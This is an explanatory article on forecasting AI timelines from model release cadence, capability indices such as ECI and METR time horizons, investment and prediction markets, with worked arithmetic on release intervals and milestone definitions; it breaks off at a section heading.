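# Forecasting AI timelines from model releases, investment and prediction markets

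## What a timeline forecast dates, and from what evidence

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers have made such forecasts for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Today's forecasters include academic survey teams, independent research groups and AI companies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the main methods: surveys of experts, crowd forecasts, models based on computing power, and extrapolation from measured trends.

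Some forecasters try to predict when AI will take over the writing of software, and when the economic growth they expect to follow will arrive. They use three public signals: how often companies release major new models, how much money is invested in AI, and the probabilities given by prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a rough probability. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine people's probability estimates without any trading.

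### Models, training and release

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its core is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units. The connections between units vary in strength, and these strengths are called weights. An algorithm sets the weights during training by running examples through the network, measuring the error in each prediction and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

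The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines it. For code, this often means reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass an automatic check. The report estimated in early 2026 that developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models do more calculation while answering. A model released under a new name may therefore use an existing base model.

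A company can use a finished model internally before releasing it, which means giving outsiders access through an app, a paid API or downloadable weights. The time between first internal use and public release is called the release lag, and it delays what anyone tracking AI by its releases can see. For example, according to dates collected by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April.

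A coding agent is a language model with added software that lets it act. An engineer gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the program, checks the error messages and tries again, with little or no help.

### The chain of inference

A forecaster who relies on public signals makes three assumptions: that model releases, investment and market prices indicate future AI capability, that capability indicates when AI will automate coding, and that automated coding will cause economic growth. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

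Sarma and colleagues treat the spending of the largest technology companies as an implicit forecast, since those companies lose a great deal if they are wrong. But the companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about AI, so the spending and the claims are hardly independent evidence. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts the technology's prospects. Prediction markets have a different weakness. A platform has to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened, and rules precise enough to judge tend to describe something narrower than the event people care about. Sarma and colleagues think this makes market dates earlier than survey dates, because the narrower event is easier to achieve.

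Forecasters who agree about AI capability can still disagree about what it implies for automated coding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI considers a crucial difference between them to be how much scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, reveal about progress towards such AI. More benchmark results will not settle that dispute, because the two disagree about how to interpret them.

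Electricity is the usual example of why economic growth may lag behind a new technology. Sarma and colleagues review historical research which found that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They add that software spreads faster than motors and wiring, citing ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The electricity precedent shows that a long delay is possible, but it is poor evidence for how long AI's delay would be.

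Confidence in the conclusion falls with each uncertain step in the chain. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the signals are right about capability by some date, an 80% chance that such capability would bring automated coding, and an 80% chance that automated coding would bring fast growth. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the forecaster can find each step likely and still have only about even odds for the conclusion. That figure covers only this route to fast growth. Growth could also speed up with coding half automated, and a company could automate its coding with a model it never releases.

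### What forecasters mean by capability

Every link except the last depends on some measure of what models can do or of what goes into making them. Four such measures come up often.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters can estimate it roughly by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Compute is an input, so it measures the size of the training effort but not how good the resulting model is.

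**Effective compute** is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same level of ability as the old one with a third of the compute, a run of 10^26 operations with the new method counts as 3 × 10^26. This adjustment requires knowing that two models are equally able, so effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a measure of ability. The AI Futures Project, which builds its forecasts on the concept, acknowledged this in August 2026 and called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". The growing role of post-training is an obvious reason to doubt that idea.

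The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** measures ability more directly. A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they score near the maximum, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%; with a steepness of 0.1, a model 10 points above it should score about 73%. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025). Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. One axis may also be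 too few to describe ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits it into four skills, partly because some tests that are trivial for people remain hard for models.

The **time horizon** measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon at this success rate will fail about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may need far less time to do them. The horizon at 80% success is shorter, so a horizon quoted without its success rate is hard to use.

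### Fixing the event

A forecaster has to define an event before choosing a date for it, because events that sound nearly the same can get very different dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

Such gaps arise partly from confusing different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is used in widespread products; and it has measurable effects on productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right.

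Four events are candidates for "the automation of software engineering":

| Event | What has to be true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most new code | More than half of the code added to a company's software comes from AI | Who decided what to build, and who checked and repaired it |
| AI completes day-long tasks unaided | An agent finishes, at a stated success rate, tasks that take a skilled person a working day | Longer projects, and work too loosely defined to set as a test |
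| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Deciding which research is worth doing |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI | Work outside AI research |

The definition of the Automated Coder follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and that of the Superhuman AI Researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Both posts come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project's earlier post, *AI Futures Model* (2025), gives stricter definitions. An Automated Coder must get as much done, without any human coders and on 5% of the company's computing power, as the company's human coders would without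 AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must meet that test and also, on 1% of the computing power, match a staff made up entirely of top researchers in research taste, the group's term for skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

These events can be far apart in time. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but those companies still employ software engineers. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest working out what the code should do, reviewing it and tracing faults. If AI writes all the code instantly, the other tasks still take 60% of a week, so the engineer works about 1.7 times as fast but is still needed.

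A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone and still need its engineers. The definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, but no company has to choose between the two, and having both may be much better than having either. The AI Futures Project reported that in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, guessed that AI would be making engineers about 20 times as fast when the milestone arrived, compared with about twice as fast at the time. If the guess is right, a company that had just reached the milestone would lose most of its coding output if it dismissed its engineers. Whether companies still employ engineers is therefore a poor test of whether the milestone has been reached, and a forecaster who picks this event needs another test.

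By contrast, a company can measure whether "AI writes most new code" is true, but this can happen long before growth changes. The day-long task is the easiest of the four to test under controlled conditions, but its implications for a workplace are much less clear. According to the August post, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

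### Expressing a forecast over dates

Once the event is defined, a forecast should spread probability over many years to reflect uncertainty about the date. Forecasters usually summarise this probability distribution with a few numbers. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

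These numbers can differ widely because the distributions are lopsided. The event cannot happen in the past, but it could be decades away. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that growth in computing power and research staff is also likely to slow in later years, which stretches the late tail further. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examined Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since revised the forecast, but its shape is typical. The mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects that most people who hear "2030" take it to mean between 2029 and 2031, when Kokotajlo gave a one-in-five chance that the event would fall outside an interval of more than two decades.

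A planner cannot judge how much to worry about next year from a forecast's median alone. In December 2025 Lifland put the median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance only by 2085. A planner could not safely ignore 2027 on that forecast, but could if the same median came with near certainty that the event would fall between 2031 and 2034.

Comparing these summaries carelessly can also make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the *AI 2027* scenario in the year they thought most likely, with medians somewhat later. When the group published new estimates, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians or model outputs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out to correct this mistake. Kokotajlo's median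 for AI at the level of top experts did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but measuring from 2027 overstates the shift by a year.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, asking researchers for the probability of an event by a given year produced a different curve from asking for the year by which it reaches a given probability, though the two should match. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

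Finally, forecasts differ in what they assume. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, so its probabilities are not directly comparable with market prices, because traders have to allow for every cause of delay. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by some date if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance of an intervention strong enough to delay it past that date. The probability to compare with the market price is then 0.8 × 60%, or 48%.

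## Counting model releases and measuring the intervals between them

Release cadence is how often a developer, or the industry as a whole, makes a new major model available. It is easy to measure because companies announce their releases. A forecaster decides what counts as a release, lists the dates, calculates the intervals between them, fits a rule to those intervals, and uses the rule to project a future date. Every step except calculating the intervals requires judgement, and those judgements can move the projected date by years.

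Some forecasters follow numbered generations, which are models such as GPT-4 or GPT-5 whose whole-number names mark a new step. These are easy to list, but there are very few of them. Other forecasters count flagship models, meaning each developer's most capable publicly available model at the time of its release. This gives them many more releases to count, but people disagree about which models qualify.

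### The GPT series

OpenAI has released six numbered generations of GPT since 2018:

| Model | Release date | Days since previous model | Ratio to previous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | 0.45 |

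In December 2023 a forecaster had only the three intervals between GPT releases up to GPT-4. Each was about twice as long as the one before, so the obvious rule was to double the last one. Doubling it from 1,020 to 2,040 days put the release of GPT-5 on 13 October 2028. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the three intervals instead gives 24 September 2028, and multiplying the last interval by the latest ratio, 2.17, gives April 2029.

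A forecaster who doubted that the intervals would keep doubling could assume that the last one would repeat, which gave a release date of 28 December 2025, or use the average of all three, 579 days, which gave 13 October 2024.

People on forecasting sites expected GPT-5 much sooner than the doubling rule implied. The community forecast on Metaculus was September 2024. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price implied a 62% chance of a release before 2025. Unlike the list of dates, these forecasters could take into account that ChatGPT had brought a rush of money and competitors into the field since GPT-3, and that OpenAI had confirmed it was working on GPT-5.

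The table below gives the errors, and also applies the three interval rules again from the day GPT-5 came out:

| Method | Forecast for GPT-5 | Error | Forecast for GPT-6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the last interval | 13 October 2028 | 1,163 days late | 27 May 2030 | 1,362 days late |
| Repeat the last interval | 28 December 2025 | 143 days late | 1 January 2028 | 485 days late |
| Average all intervals so far | 13 October 2024 | 298 days early | 23 May 2027 | 262 days late |
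| Metaculus community forecast | September 2024 | 311 to 340 days early | – | – |

The doubling rule missed GPT-5 by more than three years, and Metaculus missed it by less than one year in the opposite direction. Manifold's traders also favored the wrong outcome, but a 62% forecast should fail 38% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence against them. Repeating the last interval came closest, though this was partly luck, because the same rule missed GPT-6 by 16 months and averaging did better.

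A single case like this can show that a pattern was unreliable. The doubling rule fitted its data almost perfectly, but it has two adjustable numbers, a starting interval and a ratio, so a forecaster with three intervals has only one left to test the fit. The case cannot show that forecasting sites beat extrapolation in general, because if OpenAI had released GPT-5 a year later, Metaculus would have missed by almost two years and the repeat rule by about seven months. Ranking the methods would require dozens of questions with known answers.

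Even the doubling depends on which release date is used for GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only a smaller version then, and released the full model on 5 November. Using the later date gives intervals of 512, 205 and 1,020 days, which do not follow a doubling pattern.

The interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. On 12 September 2024 the company released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and some observers thought it improved on GPT-4 enough to count as the next generation. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the interval would have been 548 days and the Metaculus forecast would have been right to the month. When someone proposed a GPT-5 market on the prediction platform Polymarket in December 2023, users there had already asked what would happen if the model came out under a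 different name.

The meaning of the name GPT-5 was also unclear. Many people had assumed that GPT-5 would be far larger than GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been far larger than GPT-3. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead described a system that would combine several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. A forecast of when GPT-5 would arrive could therefore refer to either the next hundredfold increase in scale or the next product called GPT, which were different events.

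The five intervals recorded so far do not settle which rule to use, and the choice of rule alone moves the forecast for GPT-7 by up to 20 months. Shrinking the last interval by the latest ratio between intervals gives February 2027, and repeating the last interval gives 30 September 2027. Averaging all five gives April 2028, and doubling the last interval gives October 2028.

### The projection of one model a day

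On 22 September 2026, an animated chart of the major models released by OpenAI and Anthropic since the launch of ChatGPT drew nearly a million views on X. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the chart showed 42 models, and the average interval between releases fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted that at this rate there would be a new model every day by early 2027.

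His date does not follow from the chart. The interval fell from 73 days to 18 in three years, which is log₂(73/18), or about 2.02 halvings, one every 18 months. If it keeps halving at that pace, the fall from 18 days to one takes another log₂(18), or 4.17 halvings, which is 6.2 years. Counting from the middle of 2026, the interval would reach one day in the second half of 2032.

To reach one release a day by the end of March 2027, the interval between releases would have to halve every six or seven weeks from September. Such a break with the trend is possible, and the cause usually proposed is AI speeding up its own development. But the forecast then depends on that argument, and the chart adds little support for it.

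The 2032 date is sensitive to the number of models counted for 2023. An average interval of 73 days means the chart had about five models for that year. One more would shorten the interval to 61 days and move the projected date to the middle of 2033, while one fewer would lengthen it to 91 days and move the date to late 2031. Two data points also can't show where the trend stops. Nobody proposes that there will be a new model every hour, but the trend would reach that rate by about 2039 if the interval kept halving.

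In *The Release Clock*, the essayist Anthony Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average interval between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. He describes this as roughly halving each year, and three more halvings from 8 days give one model a day in 2029. But a fall from 38 days to 8 over three years is one halving every 16 months, which gives 2030, a date that also appears in his essay. Both dates are earlier than 2032 mostly because he starts with seven companies instead of two, so the interval is already down to 8 days.

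In a still wider count, the interval between releases has almost stopped shrinking. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives one release every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. The 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026 average one every 3.9 days. The interval shrank by 62% in 2024, by 35% in 2025 and by about 10% so far in 2026. A forecaster who had extended the 2024 drop at a constant rate would have expected one model a day in 2026. The comparison is rough, since Keenable cautions against comparing a part-year total with full years, but it is an example of this kind of projection failing within two years.

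### Pooling companies together

Adding companies to a list of model releases shortens the average interval between releases, even if no company speeds up. A company that releases a model every g days makes 1/g releases a day, and these rates add up across companies, so the average interval for the whole list is 1 / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …). If each company releases a model every 60 days, the average interval is 30 days for two companies, 10 days for six, and one day for sixty.

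The figures that 新智元 collected for 1 January to 22 September 2026, a period of 265 days, are a good illustration:

| Whose releases | Flagship models | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 33 days |
| OpenAI | 6 | 44 days |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 14 | 19 days |
| Ten Chinese developers | 28 | 9.5 days |
| All twelve | 42 | 6.3 days |

The outlet's headline used the figure in the last row, a new flagship every six days, but the ten Chinese developers averaged fewer than three models each, or one every 95 days. Pooling releases across companies also distorts the trend, because the number of companies has grown. Suppose three companies each release a model every 90 days, and two years later nine companies do. The pooled interval falls from 30 days to 10, which would look like a threefold acceleration on a chart even though each company's pace is unchanged. Segreto calls this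 a composition effect and thinks it accounts for much of the industry-wide trend in his own data.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei largely avoided the problem by measuring how often each company updated its high-performance models. It covered five American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four Chinese ones, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A Chinese summary of the survey, 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), reports that the average since April 2026 was 44 days, a third of what it had been, so the earlier average must have been about 130 days. Nine companies each releasing a model every 44 days would produce one about every five days, so Nikkei's figure is compatible with the headline of one every six. However, Nikkei's period is short, since a company on a 44-day cycle completes only three or four intervals between April and September.

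An average across companies can also hide the fact that only some of them are accelerating. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, suggested that if AI could help improve AI even slightly, the companies benefiting should release products and models more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting five companies' major releases since the start of 2023. In the year to June 2026 Anthropic made six and OpenAI five. Over the whole period, Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled.

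The other three companies in the count looked different. DeepSeek made two major releases that year, with no sign of acceleration. Google made four, but its release rate had been flat until a burst in spring 2026. Meta made none. The result fits Mollick's description, but SwiftAlerts points out that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

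Segreto also calculates the average interval between releases for individual companies. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Extending each company's trend, he projects that Anthropic would release one model a day around 2031 and OpenAI would in 2033. Google's interval lengthened in 2026, and on that trend it would never reach one model a day.

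Segreto doubts even these later dates. He thinks part of the recent speed-up happened because companies stopped saving their improvements for one big annual release, a change each company can make only once.

An average of completed intervals is biased downward because it leaves out waits that have not ended, so it can miss a company's slowdown. By July 2026, Meta had gone 15 months without releasing a frontier language model, longer than almost any interval on the lists, but the average did not include this wait. The remedy is to report each company's current wait alongside its completed intervals.

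An average can also pool different model lines from one company. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average release interval fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 57 and 60 days, so the Opus line was not speeding up over those months. The average fell because it also included Anthropic's other models.

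### Deciding what counts

Different sources can give very different release intervals for the same company in the same year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for AI (HAI), uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI maintains. OpenAI has 19 entries on it for 2025, or one every 19 days, whereas Segreto's average for OpenAI that year was 52 days. For Anthropic the two figures are close, at 52 days on Epoch AI's list and 55 in Segreto's count. OpenAI therefore released models much more often than Anthropic according to Epoch AI's list, but at almost the same rate according to Segreto's count.

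The lists can show opposite trends. Epoch AI's list has 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, so its average interval lengthened from 3.1 days to 3.8, while Segreto's fell from 38 to 14. Epoch AI chooses models by hand, based on criteria such as a technical advance, historical importance or many citations, and it keeps adding older models. Its counts for recent years may therefore still rise, which makes them weak evidence of a slowdown. The other counts show an acceleration in the flagship products of a few companies, but Epoch AI's list, which also includes models from universities and many smaller developers, shows no sign of one.

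Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases to count. SwiftAlerts set out to exclude point releases, the small updates that usually change only the number after the decimal point, but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because someone judged them to be major. Counting only whole-number versions would leave out GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls these two models incremental improvements but credits them with making coding agents reliable enough for daily use.

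At the other extreme, a forecaster could count every variant. The AI researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that companies now put out variants every week or two, "like patches to regular software". Many of these reuse an existing base model, so they take far less time to produce than newly pre-trained models. If a forecaster counts both, the average interval between releases mixes two very different production schedules.

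Models released on the same day also need a rule. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna together on the day the chart spread, and including them raises its total from 42 to 44. Segreto would count such a pair once. When different companies release models on the same day, the pooled list gains an interval of zero days. This happened on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, according to Asia Business Daily's *New AI Models in Just Two Months...AI Race Accelerates*.

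Uncertainty about release dates matters more as intervals shrink. OpenAI made the full o1 model available in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024, but Epoch AI dates it to 17 December. A 12-day difference hardly matters when generations are years apart, but it is two-thirds of an 18-day interval.

Companies know that people watch these numbers, and they control both the names and the timing of releases. In November 2026, 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* called the result "release inflation" and complained that releasing models had become a performance target. If so, any recent shortening of the intervals is partly due to companies changing what they are willing to call a new model.

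Counting only models that became the best available prevents a company from adding to the count by renaming a minor update. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) found that twenty models had held the lead since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, or about one every seven weeks. All came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. However, the count depends on how one measures the best model, and it treats tiny and large improvements the same.

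The widest counts already come close to one model a day. The bank Citi counted an average of 20 new models a month from the leading American developers in the third quarter of 2026, and 17 a month in October and November, according to an AI-written summary, 金融界's *花旗报告显示美国前沿实验室10月和11月月均发布17个模型，低于三季度月均20个* (2026). That is one model every 1.5 days, slowing to one every 1.8 days in the two months after Mostaque's post. On SwiftAlerts' count, even Anthropic took two months per model. Mostaque didn't say how to count releases, so in March 2027 he and his critics could each choose a list that supports their view. To make his prediction testable, he would have had to specify in advance which companies and kinds of model to count and how to treat same-day releases.

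## Whether shorter intervals mean faster progress

Shorter intervals between releases mean faster progress only if each release brings about as much new capability as before. The relation is an identity:

pace of progress = capability gained per release ÷ interval between releases

If the interval between model releases falls to a quarter of its old length, the pace of progress doubles when each release brings half the gain it used to, and stays the same when each brings a quarter. Release dates show the interval but not the gain, so a forecaster needs a separate measure of capability to work out the pace.

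The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such measure. In scores that Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026, the best score among models that answer without first reasoning at length rose by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. On the chart that spread in September 2026, the average interval between major OpenAI and Anthropic releases fell from 73 days to 18. Progress comes to 1.2 points over 73 days at 6 points a year, and to 0.7 points over 18 days at 14 points a year. The intervals shrank fourfold but the pace rose only 2.3 times, because the average release brought little more than half as much improvement as before. This calculation is rough because it attributes all progress at the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google set some of the records.

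Most releases set no record, and the result changes if a forecaster counts only those that did:

| | Best non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | Best reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 10 | 13 |
| Average interval | 80 days | 53 days |
| Average gain per record | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Pace from first to last | 5.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |

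Here the interval shrank by a third and the gain grew by about 70%, so larger gains contributed slightly more to the acceleration than shorter intervals did.

Counting releases can also overstate progress, because many models can come out without moving the frontier. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI scored 20 more models released between 12 June and 13 August, and none beat that record, although the trend line had risen to about 164.5 by then. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of it, which is less than the uncertainty in any of these scores, so the lull may be noise.

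### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI gets the two slopes by fitting one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts in mid-September 2024 at 137.3, when the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump of nearly 5 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace, as well as a steeper slope.

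The difference between a one-time jump and a faster rate matters to a forecaster because a jump brings a date forward only once. Suppose the target is 30 points away. At 6 points a year, reaching it takes five years. A 5-point jump shortens that to just over four years, while a rate of 14 points a year shortens it to about two.

Two lines will almost always fit past data better than one, so a better fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

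The cause of the acceleration is less certain. Epoch AI classes every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it cannot compare them with non-reasoning models from the same period. Anything else that sped up from late 2024, such as spending on training, would also steepen the second line.

### What else moves a release date

Companies have reasons to release or withhold a model that have little to do with how capable it is. A company that expects a rival to launch a model may release whatever it has ready, which shortens the interval since its previous release and shrinks the gain in capability. The same-day releases by OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 February 2026 may be an example, though a single shared date could be a coincidence.

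Other releases lower the price of a capability that already exists. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, 12 days after GPT-5.4. Epoch AI gives it a score of 149.3, seven points below GPT-5.4 and about level with GPT-5, which was released seven months earlier. A cheaper model can bring AI to more users without advancing the frontier of capability.

Safety testing can lead a company to cancel a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The release dates therefore show one long interval instead of the two short ones OpenAI had planned, even if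 the research behind the models never slowed.

Governments began to affect release dates in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later, a delay longer than the average interval on the September chart. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A forecaster could date such a model from its limited release or its general release. The choice was harder for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced it in April without making it available to the general public.

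All these delays change the release lag, which affects intervals in a simple way:

interval between public releases = interval between first internal uses + change in the lag

Suppose a company has a new model ready every 60 days. If it always waits 40 days before release, the public also sees a new model every 60 days, so the pace looks right even though each model is already 40 days old. If the wait grows by 20 days with each model, the public interval becomes 80 days and progress looks a quarter slower than it is. If the wait shrinks by 20 days each time, the interval becomes 40 days and progress looks 50% faster than it is. This apparent speedup has to end soon, because the wait cannot fall below zero.

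If progress speeds up, the capability gap between internal and public models can widen even if the lag stays the same. Mythos Preview's lag was six weeks. Six weeks of progress is 1.6 points at a rate of 14 points a year, and 3.2 points at twice that rate.

Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that releases of frontier models were clearly slowing while the gap between public and internal models grew, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. His examples were OpenAI's next model, which had not been released, and an Anthropic model called Metis, which he said had finished training in February. He blamed politics and complained that the companies had added overly aggressive filters to their models to placate regulators.

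No model set a new ECI record between 9 June and 1 September, which fits Patel's account. The counts of releases were near their highest that quarter, which seems to conflict with his claim, but they include many minor models. The slowdown he described was short at OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra two weeks later. Outsiders cannot check when Anthropic finished training Metis, and the size of the gap depends on such dates.

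### The jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic scores its models, including unreleased ones, on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says AECI combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so an 8-point gain that would have taken about six months at that rate took two.

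To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits two lines that join at a chosen model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Its first results depended heavily on where the lines joined. When they joined at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. When they joined one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The 67.4 figure is little more than the slope between two models. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, scored only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above it.

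Mythos Preview also did not stand out on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI has no score for it, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside conversion of about 161, which he thinks is slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for early April was at 159.5, and its 90% range for the next record-setting model was about 157 to 164. Mythos Preview was therefore roughly on the industry's trend, although it was far ahead of Anthropic's own.

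Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke or Anthropic catching up with rivals. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat at the same rate; Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggests a much larger model. The model could have learned general skills that help with all long tasks. Finally, AI could have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Writing soon after the announcement, Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible, because he doubted that earlier models had helped researchers enough to explain the jump.

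### METR's assessment of Anthropic

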